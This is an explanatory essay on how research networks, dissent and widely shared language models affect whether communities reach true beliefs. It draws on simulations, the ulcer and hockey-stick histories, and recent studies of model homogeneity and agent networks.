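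They also point out that Zollman's result strangely implies that researchers should share less data exactly when data are hardest to get. Requiring more evidence before anyone rejects a theory would prevent the same mistake without hiding results. Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025), in *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, likewise found that cutting connections is only one of several ways to avoid converging too soon, and that gains in accuracy often require a lot of resources.

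Nobody knows how often real research falls within the range where fewer connections help. Many scientific questions do involve small effects, small samples and only a few research teams. But real teams differ from the model in ways that could matter more than any of these, such as how readily they check one another's work.

Zollman's 2025 survey of the field, *Beliefs and Social Networks*, says there is no simple relationship between the shape of a network and what its members come to believe, and that whether more connections are good or bad depends on what the group is trying to learn. It accepts that diversity helps with hard problems but does little for easy ones, because individuals can usually solve those on their own. Some ways of keeping a group diverse slow agreement or split the group into hostile camps.

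The survey also covers experiments in which people search for good solutions while seeing only some of the other participants' attempts. Limiting what they see sometimes improves the group's performance, because they try a wider range of solutions. This supports the general mechanism, but the groups are small and the tasks are artificial. Many of the models' predictions about whole communities remain untested.

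### Why the published data can mislead too

Suppose the three researchers pool their results, go back to the old method and use it on 10,000 more patients over the next ten years. A reader who collects every published result will find 11 successes in 30 for the new method and about 5,000 in 10,000 for the old one. Although the three tests of the new method were independent and nobody copied a number or hid a failure, both the doctors' opinions and the data favour the worse method.

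Publishing everyone's evidence would usually break an information cascade. It doesn't help here, because once the doctors became convinced that the old method was better, they stopped collecting the evidence that would have shown they were wrong.

The data preserve the remaining uncertainty, which a count of opinions loses. All three doctors prefer the old method, so a count would suggest certainty, but they have results from only thirty patients. Starting from Beta(3, 2), those results still leave an 11% probability that the new method is better. The group gets stuck because its members test only the method they believe is better, though pursuit, meaning work on a hypothesis or a test of it, doesn't require believing it. A doctor who gives the new method an 11% chance is right to bet against it, given what she knows, but she might still think it worth another trial.

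At this stage, the new method lacks the substantial evidence that would make it a well-supported minority hypothesis. The revised ratio of bacteria to human cells, by contrast, drew on measurements that researchers had already published. A language model that weighed published evidence perfectly could have found the right ratio in 2016, but it couldn't learn from trials that nobody had run. At most, it could report that the evidence against the new method is thin.

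Researchers can also mislead themselves by where they choose to look, even if they never stop collecting data. In *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, Louis and Dubova (2026) ran 2,301 simulations of scientists studying an artificial world with some regular regions and a lot of noise. Each scientist chooses where to take measurements, fits a small neural network to the results as her theory, and sometimes copies parts of a colleague's theory. She can judge a theory only by the data she has collected, but Louis and Dubova could also test it on new points from the part of the world it was meant to explain.

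The simulated scientists overestimated their theories whatever their copying habits, but they did so more when they preferred to copy theories that seemed successful. Such groups quickly discarded poor theories but explored a narrower range and missed better ones. The overestimation was also greater in more complex worlds. It arises partly because Louis and Dubova designed the scientists to tend to take new measurements where their theories had already done well. Real scientists sometimes look for cases where a theory might fail, which should reduce the overestimation.

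The philosopher Paul Feyerabend argued that an accepted theory's failures often show up only when researchers compare it with an incompatible rival. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) draws on this idea in a simulation of two eighteenth-century theories of burning. The phlogiston theory predicts that a burning solid loses mass because it releases a substance, while the oxygen theory predicts that it gains mass because it takes up oxygen. In the simulation, both theories start with the same prediction about how much gas the solid takes up, so measuring mass is the direct way to tell them apart.

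Hallgren and colleagues set the simulated world to match the oxygen theory. Eight researchers measured gas and eight measured mass. When the groups shared only what each theory led them to expect, the gas group came to favour phlogiston and the mass group came to favour oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they favoured each theory, both groups favoured oxygen. More communication helped here because one group had evidence that the other lacked. If the gas group had published most of the papers, a reader who counted papers would have concluded that phlogiston was right.

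Even when someone runs the missing test, the correction may not reach everyone who learned the mistake. Zollman describes a model by LaCroix, Geil and O'Connor in which people pass on a correction only if they had already heard the false claim. The correction therefore spreads less widely than the claim did, and documents that repeat the claim can keep outnumbering those that correct it.

The ulcer papers show that a reader can learn little from the number of papers on a theory. A reader in 1953 could see that almost none of them named bacteria as a cause, but not whether researchers had tested the idea thoroughly and rejected it or had simply stopped looking. To find out, she would have had to check which microbes the early experiments had tested and whether anyone had looked for others.

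## Which kinds of dissent help a community find the truth

The three doctors who gave up a better treatment would probably have found their mistake if one of them had kept using it. Several changes to the model make one doctor do so. Smaldino, Moser and colleagues (2024) argue in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* that most of these changes work by extending transient diversity. These changes either widen the range of solutions a group tries or slow the spread of information within it. The group settles on a better solution but takes longer.

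The models behind this claim come from fields as different as management and evolutionary biology, but they all assume that members can compare solutions directly, that the problem is too hard for one person, that everyone agrees on how good each solution is, and that everyone wants the group to succeed. Real dissenters often disagree about how good a solution is, and some don't want the group to succeed.

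### Ways of keeping a rival alive

One remedy is for researchers to start with stubborn beliefs. Each of the three researchers began with a Beta(3, 2) distribution, and the pooled result of 11 successes in 30 patients lowered her estimate from 0.6 to 0.4. If she had begun with Beta(30, 20), her estimate would also have started at 0.6, but the same results would have lowered it only to 0.51, the mean of Beta(41, 39), so she would have kept testing the new method.

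Stubbornness harms patients when the new method is worse. If it works 45% of the time, a researcher who starts with Beta(3, 2) needs about 10 patients, on average, to stop preferring it. One who starts with Beta(30, 20) needs about 100, and about five fewer of them recover than would have with the old method.

Zollman found in 2010 that stubbornness and sparse communication each help a group, but that together they make diversity "too stable" and leave the group worse off than either does alone (quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*). A stubborn researcher who needs 100 results can get them in four rounds if she and two colleagues each share ten per round, but she needs ten rounds by herself. With stronger beliefs and fewer contacts, a group may never agree, and some members keep using the worse method.

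Inexact communication can also help a group. Smaldino and colleagues describe a model in which people copy a neighbour's solution one element at a time and sometimes keep their own element by mistake. Error rates of up to 50% improved the group's final solution, because a faulty copy is often a solution that nobody has tried. But errors and missing connections also obstruct the spread of good solutions. *Group problem solving* (2024) examines this trade-off in simulations.

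Separating people for a limited time avoids much of this drawback. The four teams that produced images of a black hole for the Event Horizon Telescope worked in isolation and compared their pictures only at the end, so one team's error couldn't influence the others. Stafford's *When less (communication) is more (collective intelligence)* describes an experiment in which people worked on a problem in groups of three. At least one member found the best solution in 44.1% of trials when members never saw one another's solutions, and in 33.3% when they always did. Groups whose members saw one another's solutions every third round found the best solution about as often as the isolated groups, and their average solution was about as good as that of the groups that always shared.

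Wu (2023), in *Better than Best*, keeps communication the same but varies how people use what they hear. In her model, a research approach is a string of 20 yes-or-no choices, which allows over a million approaches. The value of each choice depends on several others, so a researcher can reach an approach that no single change improves, even though a much better one exists. Researchers alternate between trying single changes and copying their neighbours. In one community of 100, they always copy the best approach they can see, while in the other they copy a random neighbour whose approach is better than their own.

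The community that copied the best did better at first, but the other community finished with higher scores because its members had explored more regions before they agreed. Its advantage was greatest when researchers had many connections, and it held in every setting where they copied less often than once a round. When researchers copied every round, they sometimes all moved to one improvement before anyone had properly explored the alternatives.

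Researchers in Wu's model never move to an approach that scores worse than their current one, so following her rule is less demanding than being stubborn. But they still do worse early on. In a mixed community, those who copied the best performers scored higher at the start and then shared in what the others discovered. Each researcher therefore has a reason to leave the exploring to someone else.

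Funding and credit can change that incentive. Suppose the three doctors have gone back to the old method, but a grant pays each of them to give the new one to one patient in ten. If the new method works 45% of the time, one fewer patient will recover for every 200 they treat. If it works 55% of the time, their pooled estimate will return to one half after about 70 more trials, or about 24 rounds.

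A funding agency could similarly reserve a small share of its budget for less promising theories, or hold a lottery among sound proposals, with better odds for the favourites. Credit can also draw scientists to neglected theories without a special budget, because those who work on them have fewer competitors for any discovery. But most of the money spent on less promising theories will produce no breakthrough, and the scientists who work on them risk their careers. Agencies also have to judge which of these theories deserve a share. In the United States, businesses pay for about 72% of research and development, so public agencies can steer only part of it.

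Experiments with people give the general principle mixed support. Smaldino and colleagues report that, in a game where players combine ingredients to make better medicines, over half of the partly connected groups escaped an early dead end, while none of the fully connected groups did. But in a large study by Mason and Watts, fully connected groups did best even on complex problems, and members of these groups kept trying different solutions although they could see everyone else's. People may therefore need less protection from one another's results than simulated agents do.

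### A minority with a better solution

Most of these models start before the community has agreed. A minority that learns of a better solution afterwards faces a different problem. In England in 1721, Lady Mary Wortley Montagu promoted variolation, a practice she had seen in Turkey of infecting people with material from smallpox sores to make them immune. Most doctors rejected it. She had her own children treated and persuaded other aristocratic women, and wider support followed.

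Heydari Fard (2025), in *Challenging the Consensus*, models such cases with 40 agents who have four neighbours each. Eight agents share a solution with a value of 0.619, and the other 32 share one with a value of 0.290. Agents adopt a neighbour's solution if it looks better than their own, but they also like to conform. If $V$ is a solution's value and $x$ is the number of an agent's neighbours who belong to her group and share her solution, it appears to her to be worth

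$$U = 0.5\,V + 0.5\,\frac{x}{4}$$

| Neighbours who agree | Apparent value of the better solution | Apparent value of the worse solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.65 |

A member of the minority who has no allies nearby values the better solution at 0.31. Her neighbour in the majority, who has three allies, values the worse solution at 0.52, so she switches to it. If the eight members of the minority sit together, one at the edge of the cluster may have two allies, which raises the apparent value of the better solution to 0.56, and her neighbour switches instead. The whole population adopted the better solution in 88% of runs when the minority sat together and in 25% when its members were scattered, though agreement took longer with a cluster.

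Conformity causes most of the difficulty a minority has in spreading a better solution. Without conformity, the better solution often spread even from a scattered minority. Clustering the minority had little effect if the majority was still exploring, and it didn't help a minority whose members disagreed with one another.

When Heydari Fard gave the minority the worse solution, that solution almost never prevailed, with or without a cluster. This offers limited reassurance about real disputes, because her agents can perceive each solution's true value, distorted only by conformity. In a real dispute, people disagree about the value of the minority's idea, and a close-knit group can go on overrating its own idea.

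### Holding two theories at once

A researcher can consider one theory without giving up another. In Hallgren and colleagues' simulation of burning, each agent keeps both the phlogiston theory and the oxygen theory. For each theory, she has a set of expected measurements and a separate probability that it is right. She can therefore tell other agents what a theory predicts, how strongly she favours it, or both.

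One of the experiments tests what happens when the evidence changes. For 80 rounds, 24 agents see a burning solid lose mass, as the phlogiston theory predicts, and then it starts to gain mass. From that point, four agents get full measurements, while the other twenty get only very weak evidence about gas and mass. If $z_t$ is an agent's log odds for oxygen over phlogiston, $\bar z_t$ is the group's average and $s_t$ is the agent's own new evidence, sharing support gives

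$$z_{t+1} = 0.98\,z_t + 0.02\,\bar z_t + s_t$$

In every round, each agent moves her support for the theories 2% of the way towards the average and then adds what she has observed. The twenty poorly informed agents became nearly certain of the oxygen theory when they shared support in this way, but did not get that far in the simulation's 600 rounds when they didn't. Sharing predictions alone slightly improved their forecasts but made them change theories even more slowly than no communication at all, probably because their colleagues' figures also helped the phlogiston theory fit the new measurements, which made the theories harder to tell apart. Agents who shared both support and predictions changed fastest.

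Agents who tell colleagues which theory they favour give them a verdict without the reasons. This worked here because the four well-informed agents were right. If their measurements had misled them, sharing their preference could have spread the mistake. The experiment also doesn't test whether it helps to keep an unpopular theory, because the agents can't drop a theory or choose what to measure. Hallgren and colleagues raise a related concern about language models. A model that summarises each theory's predictions, but doesn't track which theory the evidence favours, would pass on estimates without a verdict.

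### When dissent does harm

The poorly informed agents could change their minds because they trusted colleagues who disagreed with them. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018) instead models agents who investigate several unrelated questions and see everyone's results, but give less weight to results from people whose beliefs differ from their own. An agent who disagrees with a colleague about one question therefore also discounts that colleague's evidence about the others.

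When people in the model distrust those who reach other conclusions, the community splits into factions whose members agree on every question, even though the questions are unrelated. Their beliefs are also generally less accurate than they would be without the distrust. Nobody in the model is obviously unreasonable, since people who trust their own judgement have some reason to doubt those who disagree with them. Smaldino and colleagues cite a model in which a little distrust between groups helps by prolonging the search, but too much makes the disagreement permanent.

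Interested parties can also mislead a community with genuine results. Suppose a rival manufacturer pays for 100 trials of the new treatment that works for 55% of patients, with ten patients in each trial. By chance, about 26 of the trials will record fewer than five recoveries. If the manufacturer publicises only those, readers will see separate, accurately reported trials that all favour the worse method.

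Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, consider the American Enterprise Institute's offer of $10,000 to scientists for results that contradicted an international climate assessment. They think the offer was wrong, but they also think motive is a poor test of whether to dismiss research. Scientists often hope for a particular result, and a desire for fame or money can lead them to useful questions that others have neglected. Some climate sceptics sincerely believe what they say, and outsiders can seldom establish anyone's real motives.

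Biddle and Leuschner's main example is the "hockey stick", a graph of past temperatures in the northern hemisphere that Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes published in 1998. Stephen McIntyre and Ross McKitrick attacked it in 2003, using an incorrect version of the data. In 2005, they argued that the graph's shape came from the way Mann's team had centred tree-ring measurements. Biddle and Leuschner reply that the critics had discarded a pattern containing the warming signal as if it were noise. A congressman then cited press coverage of the dispute in a letter demanding Mann's computer code, funding sources and research history. Mann lost research time answering the letter and had to hire lawyers.

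Biddle and Leuschner identify two ways in which such dissent holds back science. Researchers have to answer an endless series of unhelpful objections, and some become afraid to study a subject or to state their conclusions firmly. They count dissent as harmful when four conditions hold together:

- Wrongly rejecting the accepted conclusion would probably have severe consequences.
- The dissenting research violates established standards.
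- It reduces the risk to producers by increasing the risk to the public.
- Those two risks fall largely on different people.

*On epistemically detrimental dissent* objects that severe consequences and outside agendas are neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of harm. It holds that dissent is harmful when skewed research reaches the public effectively. That would include the manufacturer with 26 selected trials, even if the choice of treatment mattered little.

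Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann, in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), accept that some dissent is harmful but doubt that anyone can reliably identify it. Scientists disagree about which standards apply, and a campaign against harmful dissent may also silence useful dissent. The dispute over the hockey stick graph supports their caution. In 2006, a US National Research Council panel agreed with critics that the centring method could bias the shape of such graphs, although it found little effect on this one, and the main conclusion survived.

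### Tests for a well-supported minority hypothesis

Readers deciding what to believe can usually ignore the dissenters' motives and examine their hypothesis. Miriam Solomon defended a standard of this sort in *Social Empiricism* (2001). She thinks a community should remain divided while each rival theory has some empirical success of its own, and should divide its effort in proportion to those successes. It should agree only when one theory has all the successes. On her view, ambition and ideology do no harm as long as they favour each theory about equally.

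Four tests can help establish whether a minority hypothesis has such successes. The bacterial theory of ulcers passed all four within a few years of its revival in the early 1980s.

**Independent evidence.** A dissenting claim has stronger support when more of its lines of evidence would survive if one turned out to be mistaken. Robin Warren saw the bacteria in stomach tissue under a microscope. In a separate study of 100 patients, Barry Marshall and Warren found them in all 13 who had ulcers of the upper intestine. Later trials tested whether killing the bacteria helped. A staining error could explain what appeared on the microscope slides but not a change in patients' health.

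**A successful prediction** supports a hypothesis to the extent that the result would have been unlikely if the rival hypothesis were true. Science-Based Medicine's *H. pylori, Plausibility, and Greek Tragedy* reports that treatments that reduced acid healed more than 90% of ulcers, compared with about 30% for a placebo, which was an impressive success for the acid theory. But if bacteria weaken the stomach's lining and acid then damages it, reducing acid should also help under the bacterial theory. A trial published by Marshall and colleagues in 1988 distinguished the theories much better. Within a year, ulcers returned in 84% of patients who still had the bacteria and in 21% of those who had been cleared of them. If the bacteria were harmless, the two figures should have been similar.

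Dissent can help a community find the truth by explaining anomalies. Ulcers that healed with acid-reducing drugs usually came back when patients stopped taking them. Supporters of the acid theory could describe this as a lasting tendency to produce too much acid, but the bacterial theory gave a specific cause that doctors could remove. An explanation counts for less if a theory's supporters invented it to fit the anomaly, and for very little if every anomaly needs a new explanation.

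**Response to failed tests.** Supporters can nearly always blame a failure on something other than the hypothesis. Their excuse is worth taking seriously if others can check it. Marshall and Warren's first attempts to grow the bacteria failed because the laboratory threw the dishes away after two days. One set stayed in the incubator over the long Easter weekend of 1982, and the bacteria grew. Any laboratory could test the claim that they needed more time. By contrast, the virologist Peter Duesberg argued that recreational drugs, not HIV, caused AIDS. Researchers who had followed men in San Francisco reported in 1993 that only those with HIV developed AIDS, whatever drugs they used. Duesberg disputed their analysis and kept his theory.

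None of the tests depends on how many people accept the hypothesis. The revised ratio of bacteria to human cells does well on independent evidence, although all its measurements of bacterial density came from stool. The new treatment that the three doctors abandoned would fail the tests for lack of evidence, even though it is better.

### Testing a hypothesis without believing it

The three doctors may have good reason to test the new treatment again, even though their results leave only about an 11% chance that it is better. For simplicity, suppose the new treatment works for either 55% or 45% of patients, and the old treatment works for 50%. The doctors are considering a trial of 400 patients, after which they will give 10,000 more patients whichever treatment looks better.

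If the new method is worse, the trial costs 20 recoveries, and if it is better, the trial gains 20. The expected cost is therefore

$$0.89 \times 20 - 0.11 \times 20 \approx 16 \text{ recoveries}$$

With odds of about 8 to 1 against the new method, the doctors should switch only if at least 206 of the 400 patients recover. That happens about 93% of the time if the new method is better and about 0.5% of the time if it is worse. The right choice of method is worth 500 recoveries among the later patients, so the expected benefit is

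$$0.11 \times 0.93 \times 500 - 0.89 \times 0.005 \times 500 \approx 49 \text{ recoveries}$$

The trial is worth running even though the hypothesis is probably false. If there were only 1,000 later patients, the benefit would fall to about five recoveries, too few to justify the trial's cost. Whether to run the trial therefore depends on how much people will use the result, which has no bearing on whether the hypothesis is true. The probability that it is true remains 11% until the results are in.

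In the basic network model, each researcher tests whichever method she thinks is better, so she keeps testing a method only while she believes it is better. Stubbornness helps because it keeps her testing. The researcher who starts with Beta(30, 20) keeps working on the new method because she still estimates its success rate at 0.51. But her strong starting belief also makes her a poor source for someone who wants to know how well the method works. A colleague with a weaker starting belief and a grant to test the method can do the same experiments and report 0.40.

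The argument for transient diversity therefore supports testing some hypotheses more than their present probability suggests, but not reporting a higher probability for them. A hypothesis can also be worth studying for what it might lead to. A drug that is worse than its rival by itself may be much better in combination with another treatment, and nobody will find out if all research on it stops.

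The calculation leaves out an ethical limit on trials. Doctors should enrol patients only when there is real uncertainty about which treatment is better. If nearly all doctors think the new treatment is worse, they may have to look for other evidence first, for example in the laboratory. Doctors should tell a patient who asks which treatment to choose that the old one is probably better, even if they have applied for money to study the new one.

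## What happens when many people consult the same models

The three doctors gave up a better treatment after hearing one another's disappointing results. Doctors who never speak to each other can make the same mistake if they all ask the same language model. A widely used model spreads its errors among people who would otherwise have reached their views separately.

Suppose 101 doctors judge independently and are each right 60% of the time, which makes their majority right about 98% of the time. If they all adopt the answers of a model that is right 90% of the time, each doctor improves from 60% to 90%, and so has a good reason to use it. But their majority falls from 98% to 90%, because there is now only one opinion to count. The majority's accuracy can also fall if only some of them adopt the model's answers. When the model is wrong and a fraction $c$ of the doctors copy it, the share who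 are right averages $0.6(1-c)$, which drops below one half once $c$ passes one sixth.

*Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) describes a similar effect on what people read. If chatbots and AI search summaries are easier to access than libraries, and their answers are all alike, people become less likely to encounter other views. Some of this narrowing is deliberate, since developers use post-training to make answers more accurate and less toxic.

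### How far the comparison with research networks holds

A shared language model is only partly like a very dense research network, in which researchers can stop testing a theory too soon. Researchers in models of such networks exchange data, whereas a language model mostly passes on conclusions. A doctor who asks it which treatment is better usually gets a verdict without the patient results behind it. She is more like a diner who sees a crowd entering a restaurant and follows without knowing why the others chose it. Such a cascade of copying can end as soon as someone with better evidence acts on that evidence.

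Users often have evidence that the model lacks, such as what a doctor learns by examining her patient. Whether her judgement still reflects that evidence can depend on when she sees the model's answer. According to *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026), people who commit to a judgement before seeing advice can preserve a signal separate from that advice, while early advice can supply knowledge they lack. Writing down a diagnosis first therefore helps most when the doctor knows something that the model doesn't.

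People can also consult several competing models, but this adds little if the models make the same mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 questions from the prediction site Metaculus whose answers were already known. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77. By the formula for correlated judges, three forecasters with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

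The figure probably exaggerates how alike the models are. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even though neither had learned anything false. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but these come from earlier research on other questions.

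Spiro also looked for signs that people had absorbed the models' errors. On 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the Metaculus community's forecasts later moved slightly towards the models' answers, but its general movement towards the truth accounted for this. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. It also compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones after 1 February 2023, when none of the three models had been released. It provides very little evidence about people who consult models every day.

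Metaculus forecasters before ChatGPT were most biased on much the same subjects as the models were. The comparison covers only five subject areas, but it fits the idea that models learn biases from human writing. If they do, a model's agreement with popular opinion adds little support for that opinion.

### Good advice that leaves a group worse off

A shared adviser can cause premature consensus without giving anyone harmful advice. In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) simulated 100 researchers. As in Wu's model, each researcher's approach is a string of 20 interdependent yes-or-no choices. Half the choices concern computation, such as which software to use to predict a drug's properties. The other half, such as how to run a trial with patients, are outside the AI system's competence.

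In each round, a researcher copies her most successful neighbour, tries changing one choice within her own expertise, or asks the AI. The AI gives her the computational choices of the most successful researcher in the whole community. She adopts them only if they improve her results, so bad advice wastes only that round.

Communities with the AI did better at first, and their transient diversity was about 25% lower on average. Whether they also finished ahead depended on the problem. When the two halves of the problem could be solved almost separately, moderate use of the AI helped. When the best software depended heavily on how the trial was run, the AI helped little or not at all, and communities that used it frequently ended up worse off than those without it.

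Fazelpour and colleagues identify two causes. Researchers who adopt the best approach found so far tend to settle near it, and those who seek advice that turns out not to suit their project lose a round they could have spent exploring. Early gains often turned into losses in the most capable communities, where each researcher could explore 15 of the 20 choices on her own, while communities where each could explore only five kept a small benefit.

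Drawing the advice at random from the top tenth of researchers helped only when the problem's two halves were nearly separate. Telling each researcher which single computational choice to change, given all her other choices, helped in more cases. At low rates of use, this personal advice preserved as much diversity as having no AI. But the AI needed every detail of each researcher's approach and the true value of each possible change, which Fazelpour and colleagues call highly idealised. Their simulated AI also has no training corpus and never misreports what works, so the results can't show how often real models cause this kind of harm.

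### Hypotheses that models leave out

Models can also influence research by suggesting what to test. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, collected 121,640 preprints (papers posted online before journal publication) from biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A model extracted each paper's puzzle, background facts and hypotheses. Another 26 models then saw only the puzzle and the background, and each proposed as many hypotheses as the paper had. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part in rating proposals based on their own papers, 5,259 gave usable ratings.

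The models rarely proposed a null hypothesis, which predicts that an expected effect or difference is absent. Authors proposed one in 0.8% of papers, and every model did so significantly less often. When the authors had proposed one, none of the models did in 90.6% of cases. Research systems that could search the web rarely proposed one either. (An automatic classifier counted the null hypotheses, so this result doesn't depend on the scientists' ratings.)

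The comparison is slightly uneven because authors had experience and sometimes preliminary results that the models lacked, although giving the models a paper's introduction didn't close the gap. People seldom propose null hypotheses, and the models propose them even less often. Bao and colleagues suspect that publication bias in the training text is the cause. They also considered post-training, which can make models too agreeable, but base models did not consistently propose more null hypotheses.

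Models don't always propose a narrow range of ideas. The 19 models that didn't reason before answering produced hypotheses that closely resembled one another. The seven reasoning models produced more varied hypotheses, with no significant difference in variety from those of human authors. The comparison measured how similar the texts were in meaning, which can't distinguish a new mechanism from a new object of study. The reasoning models also still proposed null hypotheses less often than human authors did.

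Scientists may then narrow a varied list themselves. Those in the survey were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, and a hypothesis's probability influenced their choices more than twice as much as its novelty. This habit stops researchers from testing unlikely theories that are worth testing. Replacing the scientists with model judges wouldn't solve the problem. The judges scored nearly every idea slightly above the middle of the scale and rated models' hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. DeepSeek-R1, for example, gave the models' hypotheses an average novelty score of 7.30 out of 9, compared with 6.20 for the authors'.

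Bao and colleagues looked for a matching change in 39 million papers in medicine and social science. The share of abstracts with at least one null statement had been rising, but it fell after ChatGPT's release. The timing fits their explanation, but the data don't show which authors used a model.

### When the most common answer takes over

When many people ask a model the same thing, the most common answer can crowd out the rest. Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, had GPT-4 Turbo write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. In stories about births in Uttar Pradesh, the "general" castes, which are outside the official disadvantaged categories, were overrepresented by 54 percentage points relative to their share of the population. Hindus were overrepresented in every state. Asking for "another" or "a different"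 story sometimes corrected the caste balance and sometimes overcorrected it, but in three of the states it did little to increase the share of religious minorities.

Seth and colleagues suggest that the model has a "winner-take-all" tendency that turns a slight advantage in the training data into near-total dominance in the output. Their results don't establish this, because they compared the stories with India's census, not with the training text, which is not public. If most written accounts of Indian weddings are about Hindus from general castes, the model may have matched the proportions in its training text. Hindus are also far more than a slight majority in India. The suggestion is plausible, since decoding can exaggerate a majority, but testing it would require a model whose training text is public.

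Less variety in a model's answers isn't always a loss. A model that gave a different ratio of bacteria to human cells each time would only be wrong more often. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, therefore count only valid answers. If $A$ is the set of valid answers to a question and $A'$ the set that a model gives, its coverage is

$$\frac{|A \cap A'|}{|A|}$$

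Rewording an answer or adding a false one doesn't raise this figure. A model could draw on every social group and still leave out most of what those groups know. When asked to write about a famous physicist, models named about 6% of those on Wikipedia's list, most often Einstein. When asked ten times to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, they gave Euclid's proof every time, although mathematicians have published at least 200 proofs.

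Kirsten and colleagues distinguish accessible diversity, which people see when they ask in the ordinary way, from latent diversity, which persistent questioning can bring out. In one case, accessible diversity was only a hundredth of latent diversity. Asking for several answers at once, or for alternatives afterwards, produced more valid names from every model. But when Qwen 2.5 was repeatedly asked for new names, 71% of those it gave were invalid. According to Kirsten and colleagues, *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) found more variety in the factual claims of newer models, though still less than in web search results.

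This definition works well for physicists and proofs, but it is harder to apply to a disputed question, because someone has to decide which answers are valid. A list taken from an encyclopedia would leave out a well-supported minority hypothesis that encyclopedias had not yet accepted. For the question of what causes ulcers, a better list would include every hypothesis with substantial independent evidence, along with the strength of that evidence.

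### When model output becomes training text

People publish text that models have written, and developers then train new models on it. Suppose 60% of the documents on a question give answer A, and a model trained on them writes at a temperature of 0.5, which squares the odds. If each new model trains only on the previous one's output, A's share rises to 69%, 84%, 96% and then 99.8%. If people who are still split 60/40 write half of each new corpus, A's share levels off at 75%. This holds only if people don't take their answers from the models.

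At a temperature of 1, the average share stays at 60%, but chance can still remove rare claims. If a claim appears in one document in a thousand, a new corpus of a thousand documents drawn at that rate has a 37% chance of omitting it, in which case a model trained only on that corpus can't learn it.

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether using several different models slows this kind of loss. They divided a set of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model with about 125 million weights. Each copy trained on its own part and wrote continuations of the passages in it. Hodel and West pooled and shuffled everything the copies had written, divided it among them again and repeated the process for ten rounds.

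They scored each model by its perplexity on original Wikipedia text. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the average loss, so a perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The single model did best at first but got worse quickly. The group of four had the best average over the ten rounds, while the group of 16 started badly and improved. With a model nearly three times as large, the best group size rose to 16. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with original text slowed the decline, especially for the single model, but larger groups still did better over time.

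Part of the benefit may come from training less on bad text, since each of the 16 models received only a sixteenth of the output. Hodel and West think this contributed, but also that a model can learn something new from another model's text. Their models are tiny by current standards. Perplexity also doesn't measure which claims survived, so a group could predict Wikipedia's prose better and still have lost a rare but correct claim.

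The models in this experiment differed because they had learned from different text. Competing commercial models train on much of the same public web, and Spiro gives this overlap as one reason their errors are correlated. Having more companies may therefore give less protection than the experiment suggests.

### Populations of models that talk to one another

Models also exchange messages without a person in between, and the results of three experiments from 2026 seem to conflict on whether it matters which models talk to which. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) told each of eight small models its own credence in a claim and another agent's credence, then measured how it revised its own. The claims included common falsehoods, such as that goldfish have a three-second memory. From 73,080 measurements, Dhayalkar built a table of each model's responses and used it to simulate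 10,000 agents over 30 rounds.

How well connected the agents were explained almost none of the variation in their final average credence. The outcome depended mostly on the wording of the messages and on each model's tendency to drift towards or away from a claim. A drift of 0.02 per round raises the average from 0.3 to 0.9 in 30 rounds. Populations of four of the models came to believe false claims. Size didn't determine which four, since they included a Qwen model with 7 billion weights but not one with 3 billion. The largest model tested had 9 billion weights, so the result may not hold for much larger ones.

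In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) studied up to 100,000 agents that meet in pairs and try to choose the same word from two options. Sparse networks slowed agreement by up to a factor of twelve. Network structure also affected how many agents had to insist on the other word to overturn an established choice. In the network with the most uneven connections, it typically took 3% of agents if they had the most contacts, 16% if they were chosen at random and 35% if they had the fewest.

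In Baumann and Starnini (2026), *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, agents running on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model decide whether to share a political post. How far a post spread depended on both its content and the network. Agents almost never shared a post when 2 of their 10 contacts had shared it, but when 20 of 100 contacts had, they shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post.

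| | Dhayalkar | Passaro and colleagues | Baumann and Starnini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | State a credence in a claim | Choose the same word as a partner | Share a post or not |
| What an agent responds to | One neighbour's credence per round | Its last five meetings | How many of its contacts have shared |
| Is there a right answer? | For the true and false claims | No | No |
| Main effect of the network | Almost none on the final average | Speed, and how easily a minority can overturn a choice | How far a post spreads |

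The experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. Baumann and Starnini's agents react to how many of their contacts agree, but Dhayalkar's can't, because they hear from one neighbour at a time. Dhayalkar also measures a population's final state, and on that point Passaro and colleagues mostly agree. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word usually won whatever the network. A bias that all the agents share seems to determine the final state in most cases, while the network affects how quickly they reach it and how easily a determined minority can sway them.

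In the word game, such a minority wins through its numbers and position, because there is no evidence for either word. Agents can't gather new evidence in any of the three experiments, so the experiments don't test whether fewer connections would keep a community of models from abandoning a good theory too soon.

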